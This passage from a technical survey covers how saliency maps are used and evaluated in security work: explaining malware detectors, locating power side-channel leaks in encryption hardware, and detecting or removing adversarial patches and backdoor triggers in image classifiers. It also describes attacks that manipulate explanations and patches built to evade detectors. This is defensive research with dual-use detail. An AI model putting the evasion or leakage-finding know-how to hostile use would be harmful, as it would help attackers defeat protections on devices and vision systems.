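If 95 of 100 features score between −0.1 and 0.1, then $\mathrm{MAZ}(0.1) = 0.95$. In one DAMD sample, 14 instructions scored above 0.2 with LRP and 2,048 with LEMNA.

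Completeness here means that a method produces a usable explanation for every input. It is unrelated to the property of integrated gradients of the same name. Stability is the overlap between the top features when the same method explains the same input twice, so two runs that share 3 of their top 10 features have a stability of 0.3. Efficiency is the time an explanation takes. Robustness is resistance to an attacker who manipulates the input so that the explanation no longer reflects the prediction.

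For DAMD, the comparison gave these results. The accuracy and sparsity columns show areas under the respective curves.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Time per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.499 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 27 ms |
| LRP | 0.504 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 15 ms |
| Plain gradient | 0.858 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 27 ms |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.833 | 0.017 | 736 ms |
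| SHAP | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.148 | 45 s |
| LEMNA | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.047 | 686 s |

Only integrated gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal had a large effect on the CNN. LIME's stability of 0.017 means that two runs shared, on average, less than one of their top 50 instructions. An app in this dataset can have more than 500,000 instructions, and LIME made only 500 random changes to each app, so its linear model had very little data to fit. The timings are only a rough guide, since integrated gradients used 64 steps yet took no longer than a single gradient.

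Across the four systems, integrated gradients had the best average descriptive accuracy at 0.431 (lower is better), followed by LRP at 0.454. Warnecke and colleagues recommend these two methods, or LIME when the weights are not available. They also say that methods with access to the weights rank higher on every criterion, but LIME's average descriptive accuracy of 0.582 was slightly better than the plain gradient's 0.600.

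It is surprising that integrated gradients did well, because it did worse than random removal on photographs in the tests by Hooker and colleagues. The results may differ because those tests retrained the network, unlike the ones here. The removal test may also favour integrated gradients, because for three of the systems it replaces features with zeros, a common baseline for the method. With that baseline, the method scores features by the effect of their difference from zero, so it should do well when the test sets them to zero.

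The methods that randomly change the input also failed on completeness. They work only if some of the changed inputs switch class. About 5 percent was sometimes enough, but only 31 percent of the harmless apps in Drebin+ reached that level. Removing properties from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so the linear model often has only one class to learn from. In one example, SHAP returned only zeros.

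No method did well on robustness. Warnecke and colleagues cite published attacks on every method except LEMNA, which the cited work had not tested, but they ran no attacks of their own. They advise against relying on most explanations where an attacker can control the input. This applies to malware analysis because the attacker wrote the file.

### Artefacts in the training data

The explanations also exposed features that had little to do with security. In Mimicus+, the number of JavaScript elements dominated the evidence for malware. JavaScript appeared in 88 percent of the malicious documents and 6 percent of the harmless ones, and many attacks use it. But the network also used the number of US letter-size boxes, which probably reflects where the documents came from. In Drebin+, a touchscreen, an entry in the app launcher and internet access together counted as evidence that an app was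 harmless, although all three are common in malware too. Its evidence for malware made more sense and included permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges.

VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs. In one example, the code copies 100 characters into a buffer that holds 50. LIME marked the copying command, where a programmer would look for the fault. Integrated gradients marked an earlier command that fills the source text, but LIME counted that command as evidence against a vulnerability. The two methods had almost equal descriptive accuracy on this system, so an explanation that makes more sense to a programmer is not necessarily more faithful to the system.

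DAMD, the CNN, did best. In malware from the GoldDream family, LRP and integrated gradients marked a sequence of instructions in a function that intercepts text messages and calls and stores their details to send to an outside server. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that all four systems rely on artefacts, but they do not name one in their discussion of DAMD. The marked sequences were identical in every member of each of the three families they examined. DAMD may therefore have memorised the code of known families, and these maps can't show whether it would recognise the same behaviour in newly written code.

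### Evaluations since 2022

Later comparisons support the preference for methods that use the network's weights. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, tested nine methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images. Methods that pass a signal back through the network, such as integrated gradients, identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP. But the methods differed widely in which features they marked as important, and security experts the team interviewed found the explanations hard to use. The team concludes that evaluating explanations requires both numerical tests and expert opinion.

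Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, compared explanation methods on five datasets of malware, phishing and network attacks. Each input was a list of 38 to 135 features, far fewer than the bytes in a file. Even on these short inputs, LIME's top ten features overlapped by only 12 to 56 percent between runs, and SHAP's by 17 to 77 percent. Occlusion, which hides features and records the change in output, did best on a test that scrambled the features each method had marked as important and checked whether the prediction changed.

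Their own network, XSEC, compares parts of the input with learned examples and produces the explanation along with the prediction. Its explanations were consistently more faithful than those from the plain gradient, LIME and SHAP, but it lost some accuracy. When detecting phishing websites, it raised false alarms for 7.1 percent of harmless sites, compared with 3.1 percent for a CNN. It was faster than LIME and SHAP, but the plain gradient was faster than XSEC on all five datasets.

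A stability of 1.000 is expected from the gradient methods and XSEC, because they involve no random choices and two runs on the same input must agree. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, considers a harder requirement, that small changes which leave the prediction intact should also leave the explanation intact, and the rerun test does not measure this.

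Other recent work adds measures of faithfulness. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) replaces random groups of features with baseline values and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in output. This tests the size of the scores as well as their order. *PROVEX* (2025) explains a detector that analyzes a graph of recorded system events and is not a CNN. Removing the part of the graph marked by the explanation lowered the detector's probability by 0.82, while keeping only that part lowered it by 0.15. The marked connections are easier to check than bytes, because an analyst can compare them with the known steps of an attack.

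A faithful explanation of readable features can still point to an artefact of the dataset. In the network traffic that Shreekumar and colleagues used, XSEC relied heavily on the minimum "time to live", a counter that limits how many devices a message can pass through. The minimum was 31 for most harmless traffic and usually higher for attacks. Shreekumar and colleagues present this as a useful clue but acknowledge that it holds only for this dataset, since the counter depends on how the computers were set up and on the route between them. A detector that relied on this pattern would probably do worse on another company's network.

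## Locating leaks in encryption hardware

Saliency maps for encryption chips can sometimes be compared with a correct answer, unlike those for malware detectors. A laboratory that knows a test chip's program and secret values can calculate when the chip's power consumption depends on those values, then check whether a saliency map marks the same moments.

### What an evaluator measures

Encryption uses a secret key to turn a message into unreadable text. The most common method, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has at least $2^{128}$ possible keys, far too many to try one by one. But the power a chip draws while encrypting depends on the data. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that sends each byte over eight wires, one per bit. It first charges all the wires, then drains those that should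 carry a 0. Byte 15, which has four zeros, drains four wires, and byte 0 drains all eight. Recharging the drained wires takes energy, so the chip's power consumption reveals roughly how many zeros the byte contained.

This is called side-channel leakage, and laboratories test for it before a product goes on sale. Masure's *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations* outlines the French scheme, in which the developer designs the component, a laboratory evaluates its security claims and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, issues the certificate. An evaluator can record power traces from a chip with known keys and train a CNN to predict one byte of the calculation from each trace. If the CNN's accuracy on new traces is higher than the 1 in 256 expected from guessing, the chip leaks.

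The designer also needs to know when the leak occurs, because that points to the instruction or circuit to change.

### Why the usual statistic misses masked leaks

The usual way to find the moment is the signal-to-noise ratio, which needs no neural network. For each time sample $X_t$, it compares how much the average power differs between values of the secret byte $Y$ with how much the power varies when the byte stays the same:

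$$\mathrm{SNR}_t = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_Y\big(\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid Y]\big)}{\mathbb{E}_Y\big[\mathrm{Var}(X_t \mid Y)\big]}$$

Suppose the secret is a single bit, and the average power is 10 units when the bit is 0 and 12 when it is 1. Each average is 1 unit from their mean of 11, so the signal variance is 1. If the noise variance is 4, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25.

Designers can defeat the signal-to-noise ratio with masking. The chip draws a random value $r$ and works with $r$ and $z \oplus r$ at different times, instead of the secret $z$. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different bits. If $z = 0$, the pair $(r, z \oplus r)$ is $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$. If $z = 1$, it is $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$. In both cases, each half of the pair is 0 or 1 equally often, so the average power at either moment does not depend on $z$. The signal-to-noise ratio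 is computed for one moment at a time and therefore misses the leak, but a neural network can combine the two moments, which together reveal $z$.

Evaluators who know $r$ can avoid this problem by computing the ratio separately for $r$ and for $z \oplus r$. Researchers use this method to establish where a masked test chip leaks.

### Gradient visualisation

Gammell and colleagues credit Masure, Dumas and Prouff (2019) with the first use of neural network explanations to locate leaks. Their method, gradient visualisation, is the plain gradient method with two changes. It differentiates the training loss instead of a class score, and it averages over many traces:

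$$m_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\, \ell\big(\Phi(x^{(i)}),\, z^{(i)}\big)}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

Here $\Phi$ is the trained network, $x^{(i)}$ is a trace, $z^{(i)}$ is the correct value for that trace and $\ell$ is the loss. The evaluator treats the peaks of $m_t$ as the moments of leakage and looks up what the chip was doing then.

Averaging makes sense here because sample 500 is the same moment of the calculation in every trace, as long as the traces are aligned. The average then describes the network's behaviour over the set of traces. In photographs, a pixel at a fixed position shows something different in each image.

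The loss is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct value. Its derivative is $-\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_t}$, so traces on which the network does badly count for more. If $\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_t}$ is the same for two traces but $p$ is 0.01 for one and 0.5 for the other, the first counts fifty times as much. Using the loss also avoids the weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret found in maps of class scores.

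### Simulated traces with known leaks

In *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks*, Gammell, Raghunathan and Roy (2024) tested gradient visualisation with a CNN on simulated traces, where they had chosen which samples leaked. They compared gradient visualisation with the signal-to-noise ratio and their own method, and scored each by how well it ranked leaking samples above harmless ones. Most of the experiments used 50,000 traces of 128 samples.

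With a single unprotected leak, gradient visualisation was the least sensitive of the three methods. It found the leak only when the secret accounted for at least about 20 percent of the variance at the leaking sample. The paper's own method began to work at about 1 percent, and the signal-to-noise ratio at a similar level.

Misaligned traces reversed the ranking of the two older methods. Some chips insert random delays so that the same instruction falls on a different sample each time. If the delay varies evenly over ten positions, the leak falls on each of them in only a tenth of the traces. The difference between the averages then shrinks to a tenth and the signal variance to a hundredth. The signal-to-noise ratio worsened quickly as the delays grew, while gradient visualisation still found most of the leaking samples. A CNN slides the same filters along the whole trace, so it can detect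 the leak wherever it falls. But the averaged map spreads the peak over every position where the leak can fall, which makes the responsible instruction harder to identify.

On masked traces, the signal-to-noise ratio, computed without knowing $r$, failed in every setting. Gradient visualisation worked if the leak was strong enough or occurred at enough samples, but it generally found only some of the leaking samples. On unmasked traces, it also missed many leaks when 64 or more samples leaked.

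These results probably overstate how well both neural network methods work. Training a network for too long makes its map worse, so for each run Gammell and colleagues kept the version that best matched the known leaks, which an evaluator can't do with an unfamiliar chip. They also say they did not tune the methods separately, so the experiments do not prove that their method is better than gradient visualisation.

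### Maps of real chips

Hettwer, Gehrer and Güneysu compared three other methods soon after Masure's team: saliency, occlusion and LRP. Their version of saliency differentiates the probability $p$ instead of the loss. Occlusion sets one sample at a time to zero and records how much $p$ changes. Researchers later added gradient times input, and versions of occlusion that hide a window of neighbouring samples or two windows at once.

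In 2025, Gammell and colleagues tested all of these on six public datasets of recordings from real devices, four running AES, one running elliptic-curve cryptography and one running RSA. The two ASCAD datasets come from a masked version of AES. The table gives the rank correlation between each map and the known leaks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what a random map would get. ALL is their new method.

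| Method | ASCAD, fixed key | ASCAD, variable key | DPAv4 (AES) | AES-HD | Elliptic curve | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient visualisation | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Saliency | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| LRP | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion, one sample | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
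| Occlusion, one window | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Occlusion, two windows | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ALL | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

LRP and gradient times input have identical scores because the networks in this test were fully connected and used ReLUs, which reduces the basic LRP rule to gradient times input. Single-sample occlusion scores close to both because it directly measures the change that gradient times input estimates. We therefore can't tell from the table which of the three works best on a CNN, where LRP often uses other rules.

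Hiding a whole window helped on every dataset, but it also blurs the map, because a harmless sample next to a leak gets part of the leak's score. Hiding two windows at once added little and takes far more computation, since a trace of 1,000 samples has about 500,000 pairs of positions.

No method did well on AES-HD. The networks hardly beat guessing there, so a map had little to explain. An evaluator should check that the network predicts the secret before interpreting its map.

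### Why maps miss repeated leaks

A chip often handles the same value many times and may leak it each time. Suppose a network estimates the value by averaging $n$ leaking samples. The estimate's derivative with respect to each sample is $1/n$, which is 0.5 for two samples but about 0.016 for 64. If imperfect training leaves a harmless sample with a derivative of 0.05, that sample ranks far below the leaking samples when there are two of them, but above them all when there are 64. The network may also use a few of the leaking samples and ignore the rest, whose derivatives are then zero.

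Gammell and colleagues express this in terms of information. A byte holds 8 bits, so however many samples leak it, together they can't reveal more than that:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big[Y; X_t \mid X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}\big] \le 8 \text{ bits}$$

Each term is the information that sample $t$ adds to the earlier samples. With 100 leaking samples, the terms average at most 0.08 bits, even if any one sample would reveal much more on its own. Gradients and single-sample occlusion change one sample and leave the others in place, so they measure roughly this small amount of added information.

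The problem was clear on the variable-key ASCAD data, where three pairs of internal values directly affect the power consumption. Each pair is enough to work out the secret. Two-window occlusion, the strongest of the older methods, clearly identified only one pair. A designer who fixed only that leak would still have an insecure chip.

Such a map can still be faithful if the network itself ignores the other leaks, so low agreement with the chip may be due to either the map or the network. Another of the 2025 tests helps to separate the two. It hides all but the samples that a map ranks highest and measures how well a trained network still predicts the secret, an idea adapted from Hettwer's team. The score is the average rank of the correct value among 256 candidates, so guessing gives about 128 and lower is better. On the variable-key ASCAD data, gradient visualisation scored 96.8 and ALL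 scored 104, although ALL agreed much better with the known leaks. Gradient maps mostly mark samples that a network can use, and their main fault is that they omit other leaks.

### An incomplete answer key

An analysis of a dataset's leaks can miss some. Benadjila and colleagues released the fixed-key ASCAD dataset with an analysis that traced its leaks to two pairs of internal values. In 2022, Egger and colleagues raised the number of pairs to four. Until then, a saliency map that correctly marked a leak from one of the other pairs would have appeared to mark a harmless sample.

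This may have affected the 2024 study by Gammell and colleagues. On recordings from the variable-key dataset, their earlier method marked many samples that the answer key listed as harmless. They blame overfitting, meaning the network had learned noise in its training traces. But their answer key used only four internal values, the two pairs from the original analysis, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real leaks.

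The answer key also relies on the signal-to-noise ratio, which detects only changes in average power. If a secret value makes the power fluctuate more without changing its average, the ratio is zero and the answer key lists that moment as harmless.

### Looking for every leak

ALL, short for adversarial leakage localization, deals with repeated leaks by hiding samples while the network is still learning. It hides each sample $t$ with probability $\gamma_t$ and adjusts these probabilities to make the network's task as hard as possible, within a fixed budget $C$:

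$$\sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{1-\gamma_t} = C$$

With a budget of 10, ALL can hide ten samples half of the time or one sample about 91 percent of the time. When the network starts to depend on one leak, ALL hides that leak more often, and the network has to learn from another. At the end of training, the samples with the highest $\gamma_t$ are the leakiest.

Like the remove-and-retrain test, ALL reveals more about the data than about any one network. This suits a chip designer, who uses the network only to find leaks in the hardware. ALL agreed best with the known leaks on five of the six datasets and came a close second on the sixth, DPAv4. Its inventors ran these tests themselves and did not use CNNs.

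In *OccPoIs*, Yap, Bhasin and Picek instead use occlusion to look for a smallest set of samples that a network needs. This set is informative about the network but is a poor guide to repairs, because the method deliberately leaves out every redundant leak. In the 2025 comparison, its agreement with the known leaks was between 0.01 and 0.07.

Another variant resembles Grad-CAM. *An Enhanced Convolutional Neural Network in Side-Channel Attacks and Its Visualization* (2020) computes gradients at the last pooling layer and stretches the coarse map to the length of the trace. If the network has halved the trace five times by that layer, each value covers 32 samples, which may include several instructions. The paper argues that Grad-CAM itself suits only networks that average each feature map after the last convolution, but Selvaraju and colleagues also used it on VGG-16, which has fully connected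 layers instead.

Gradient maps have also become part of evaluators' software. The framework from AISY Lab sums the input gradients over a chosen number of traces and also shows them for each pass through the training data. The second view shows an evaluator whether a peak persists or appears only late in training, when overfitting is more likely. *Deep Learning Gradient Visualization-Based Pre-Silicon Side-Channel Leakage Location* applies the technique before the chip is manufactured, when the designer can still change the circuit.

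## Finding stickers, triggers and forgeries in images

An attack on an image classifier often leaves a mark in the picture, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and a saliency map may locate the mark much as it locates a leak in a power trace. The mark may be an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that an attacker computes to fool an ordinary network. It may also be a backdoor trigger, which works only on a network that the attacker has tampered with, usually by slipping marked images with false labels into the training data. That network gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the mark appears and behaves normally otherwise, so accuracy tests on clean images do not reveal the backdoor. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) shows an example from earlier work in which a network reads a stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour.

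### Why a small patch should stand out

A sticker covers only a small part of the image but has to outweigh everything else in it. Suppose the visible parts of a stop sign add 8 to the score for "stop" and nothing to the score for "speed limit". The sticker then has to add more than 8 to the "speed limit" score on almost any sign. A Grad-CAM map for the network's answer, "speed limit", therefore highlights little except the sticker.

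Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector on this idea. It requires no training and no knowledge of the particular attack.

1. Classify the image and compute a Grad-CAM map for the answer.
2. Cut out the region that the map marks most strongly.
3. Paste this region onto a set of clean images and classify them.
4. Count how many of the answers change to the suspicious one. If the share is high, treat the region as malicious.

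If pasting the region onto images of 100 clean signs makes the network classify 95 of them as "speed limit", the region is almost certainly an attack. A fragment of a real speed limit sign would change few of the classifications unless it covered most of the picture. Pasting can also change a classification by hiding something important, so the test needs a control, such as a patch of the same shape filled with noise.

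SentiNet uses the saliency map only to find a suspicious region, then tests whether that region is malicious by pasting it onto other images. An unfaithful map can therefore make the detector miss an attack, but it can't easily cause a false alarm, because pasting a harmless region rarely changes the network's answer. The method is slow because it must run the network many times for every suspicious region. Doan and colleagues report that it takes about 23.3 seconds for one image in a face recognition task.

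### Removing the trigger

A car can't wait 23 seconds, and an alarm alone would not identify the sign. Februus, developed by Doan and colleagues, is designed to recover the correct answer.

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the network's answer and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Replace the most strongly marked region with a plain box.
3. Fill the box with a second network that has learned to complete pictures.
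4. Classify the repaired image.

The repair step is necessary because leaving a plain box in the image lowers accuracy by as much as 10 percent, an effect like the one Hooker and colleagues measured. The filling network learns from clean, unlabelled images with randomly placed holes. During training, two other networks evaluate its output, one using the whole picture and the other only the filled part. The defender sets the size of the removed region to the largest that lowers accuracy on held-out images by less than 2 percent.

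Doan and colleagues tested Februus on small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces. Their triggers included a flower sticker, a Post-it note, a flag pin and a facial tattoo. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
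|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.25 | 90.79 | 90.18 | 90.08 |
| German signs | 100 | 0.00 | 96.78 | 95.13 | 96.64 |
| Belgian signs | 100 | 0.12 | 97.04 | 95.60 | 96.98 |
| Faces | 100 | 0.00 | 91.86 | 91.79 | 91.78 |

Februus repairs every image instead of flagging suspect ones, so its equivalent of a false alarm is a clean image spoiled by the repair. On German traffic signs, accuracy fell by 1.65 percentage points, or about 208 of the 12,630 test images. Repaired signs that had carried a trigger were easier to recognise than repaired clean ones, probably because the map of a triggered sign marks the sticker, while the map of a clean sign marks the sign's own symbol, which Februus then erases and redraws.

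The whole process takes 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics processor. However, software stamped the triggers onto the images, so the results don't measure how well Februus works against a real sticker seen at an angle or in poor light.

Larger triggers make the repair harder. With a Post-it note covering a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack still succeeded only 1.93 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.61 percent. Doan and colleagues reply that people would notice such a large trigger, but this is less reassuring if no person is looking at the sign.

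A backdoor that responds only to certain people is harder to remove. In one test, the trigger was meant to work on 50 of 170 people, and Februus reduced its success rate on them from 97.95 to 15.24 percent. This kind of backdoor would also weaken SentiNet's pasting test. The trigger worked on up to 17.7 percent of images of the other 120 people, so if the clean images covered everyone equally, pasting it onto them would change the network's prediction for at most about 41 percent, compared with nearly all for an ordinary trigger.

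### Attacks without a patch

An attacker who can edit the image file doesn't need a sticker. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score for the wrong class has a derivative of magnitude 0.01 with respect to each number, and the attacker moves each one by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15, although each number contributes only 0.0001. Such an attack leaves no bright region in the saliency map to cut out. A backdoor trigger can likewise be a faint pattern blended into the whole picture.

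The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that many defences assume the trigger takes a certain form, for example that it occupies one place or is visually salient. *TCAP* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that process both images and text, criticises SentiNet for the same reason. TCAP's method examines how the model divides its attention and is meant to catch patches, faint noise and trigger phrases.

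A saliency map can still help detect changes to the whole image if the detector ignores where the bright pixels lie. *Poster* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a short conference summary, describes PASA, a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how much the prediction and the integrated gradients map change. PASA rejects the image if either change is unlike those seen with clean images. Like ThirdEye, it needs the map to behave differently under attack, but the map does not have to be faithful.

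Against attacks that limit the largest change to any one pixel value, PASA beat other detectors that learn without examples of attacks, by an average of 14 percent on CIFAR-10 and 35 percent on ImageNet. It did worse against attacks that keep the total change small, because those hardly affect the map. Against an attack designed to mislead both the network and integrated gradients, its AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones fell by 25 to 30 percent, though it still did better than the other detectors.

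A trigger that looks like normal content can be hard to recognize even when the saliency map highlights it. Grad-CAM found the flag pins and the tattoo in the Februus tests because the network relied on them, however ordinary they looked. But a person who sees a pair of glasses highlighted on the map of a face can't tell whether they are a trigger or just a feature the network has learned. Pasting the glasses onto other faces would help, unless the attacker has fitted the trigger to each image. A fitted trigger may do nothing on other images, in which case SentiNet would treat it as harmless.

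### Forged and spoofed faces

A forgery detector decides whether someone has altered a picture, and a face-spoofing detector decides whether a camera sees a living person or a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. The evidence may be the edge of a sheet of paper, a seam around a swapped face, or a slight change in texture across the whole image, so neither kind of fake has to contain a small region that overrides the rest.

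Such detectors often do much worse on a new dataset than on the one that trained them, and an engineer may use Grad-CAM to find out why. Suppose all the spoofed recordings in a training set come from one office. If the map highlights the wall behind the face, the detector may have learned to recognise the office, which would explain why it fails elsewhere. The map alone does not prove this, so the engineer also has to put the same faces in front of other backgrounds and check whether the predictions change, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they changed the padding around photographs of aeroplanes.

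A map that marks the face is harder to interpret, because the detector could be using those pixels in two ways. It may have learned how printed skin differs from real skin, or it may have learned the compression noise of a particular camera. The maps might look the same in both cases, but the detector's performance on a new dataset would be very different. Re-saving genuine and fake images with the same compression and then retesting the detector would show which it has learned better than another map would.

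### Why maps can be altered

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a barely visible change to an image can replace its saliency map with an arbitrary one while the network's output stays almost the same. The attack worked on six saliency methods, including integrated gradients and LRP. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that someone who controls the network can also alter its maps by changing the network itself.

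The reason is geometric. Consider all the images that give the network exactly the same output $c$. They form a surface in the space of possible images,

$$S = \{\,p : g(p) = c\,\}$$

where $g$ is the score of the predicted class. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line on a map. If the surface is nearly flat, a short step along it barely turns the perpendicular. If it bends sharply, the same step can turn the perpendicular, and so the saliency map, in a very different direction.

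A circle shows the size of the effect. A step of length $d$ along a circle of radius $r$ turns the perpendicular by $d/r$ radians. With a radius of 100, a step of 1 turns it by about 0.6 degrees. With a radius of 0.5, the same step turns it by about 115 degrees. Curvature is $1/r$, so the turn is the curvature times the distance. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a similar bound for networks. If $n(p)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

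$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance along the surface and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ comes from softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus rounds off these edges, and a smaller $\beta$ makes them rounder. Between $z = -0.1$ and $z = 0.1$, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with $\beta = 1$ rises only from 0.475 to 0.525.

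The defence replaces the ReLUs with softplus when computing the map, but keeps the original network for the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well and that lowering $\beta$ brought back the original maps of manipulated images. SmoothGrad has a similar effect, because averaging over noise also smooths the sharp bends that ReLUs create. For a network with a single ReLU unit, they prove that the two methods are equivalent if the noise has a suitable distribution. Softplus takes less compute, because it needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

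Smoothing made maps much harder to alter when the attacker targeted the smoothed method directly, but the bound still allows some change, and $C$ may be large. The smoothed map also explains a slightly different network from the one that makes the prediction.

It is unclear how much this threatens SentiNet and Februus. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and they could change every pixel, while an attacker using a sticker controls only the sticker. Doan and colleagues added noise to whole images that contained a trigger. Noise strong enough to mislead Grad-CAM also stopped the trigger from working.

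### Opponents who know the defence

Doan and colleagues also trained backdoored networks to keep the trigger out of the Grad-CAM map. On Belgian signs, a weak effort to hide the trigger had little or no effect on its removal. A strong effort weakened the backdoor and lowered the network's ordinary accuracy. Average confidence also fell below 20 percent, which could alert a defender. The result suggests that a trigger can't easily both control the output and stay out of the map. But Doan and colleagues were attacking their own defence, and a more determined opponent might find a better compromise.

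*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) argues that many patch detectors are easy to evade because they use one fixed threshold to decide what counts as salient. An attacker can design a patch that narrowly avoids crossing it. SpaNN instead adds up the feature maps of the network's first convolutional layer and applies 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95 percent of the maximum value in steps of 5. For each threshold, it counts the positions at or above it, groups neighbouring ones into clusters, and measures the number and spread of the clusters. A small CNN then uses the resulting curves to classify the image as clean or attacked. "Saliency" here means strong activation in one layer, so SpaNN needs no gradients and does not explain the network's output.

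The table gives detection accuracy in percent for patches that fooled the network. The test sets contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing gives about 50%. Of the competing methods, Themis detects dense activation, Jedi detects disordered pixel values, and NAPGuard detects the typical appearance of patches.

| Images and number of patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
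|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (INRIA), one per person | 90.2 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| People (INRIA), two per person | 95.1 | 92.6 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| ImageNet, one | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, two | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet, four | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |

Themis covers one suspicious region at a time and checks whether the output changes. This probably explains its poor results with several patches on ImageNet, since the remaining patches can still cause the wrong answer when one is covered.

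Byrd Victorica and colleagues then designed patches to evade SpaNN. The patches lost effectiveness faster than they became harder to detect, so evasion was a net loss for the attacker. The same patches also evaded Jedi and Themis more often than their developers' earlier tests had suggested.

Other papers disagree on how robust Jedi is. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that informed attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, but it counted Jedi among the more robust ones because a patch without disordered pixel values is also a weaker patch. *IAP* (2025) disputes the older premise that a patch must be salient, and reports high success rates against six defences, including Jedi. A defence that survives one informed attack may therefore fail against another, so a published robustness result depends on the strength of the attacks tested.

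*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a defence that doesn't use a saliency map and is designed for networks whose weights the defender can't see. TRIM divides the image into regions with a segmentation model and skips any region larger than a quarter of the image, since this is probably the main object or the background. It then refills the other regions one at a time and reruns the classifier after each change. If the prediction changes, TRIM treats the region as suspicious. At the end, it refills all the suspicious regions together.

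Like the filter that Kim and Canny applied to attention maps, TRIM can miss two regions that are each sufficient on their own, but it reduced the success rate of a two-trigger attack from 91.56 to 3.45 percent. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average success rate from 97.94 to 3.77 percent. It was least effective against triggers fitted to each image, which still succeeded 16.34 percent of the time.

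TRIM reduces accuracy on clean images more than Februus does, from 91.89 to 85.83 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with a loss of 0.61 points for Februus. However, the two were tested on different attacks and networks, and Februus has the advantage of access to the weights and to clean images. TRIM can also be slow. Refilling a region takes 5.87 seconds with the image generator that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use for large pictures, or 0.02 seconds with a simpler method. Their main experiments cover many kinds of trigger, but none designed to defeat TRIM.

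## What a map can tell engineers, users and safety assessors

SentiNet, Februus and ThirdEye pass a saliency map to software that acts on it, so researchers can count how often the software gets the right result. More often, a person looks at the map and concludes, for example, that a car brakes because it recognises stop signs. Even a perfectly faithful map may not support that conclusion, because it shows only where the system attends. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, distinguish this from what the system recognises there and why that matters.

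### Different rules, same map

Suppose two networks score whether a pixel belongs to a stop sign, using its red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$, each between 0 and 1. Network P computes $R$ and network Q computes $1 - B$. A pure red pixel, $(1, 0, 0)$, scores 1 in both. The plain gradient map shows the largest absolute derivative of the score with respect to the three colour values, which is also 1 in both, so the maps are identical. If the pixel fades to white, $(1, 1, 1)$, P's score stays at 1 and Q's falls to 0.

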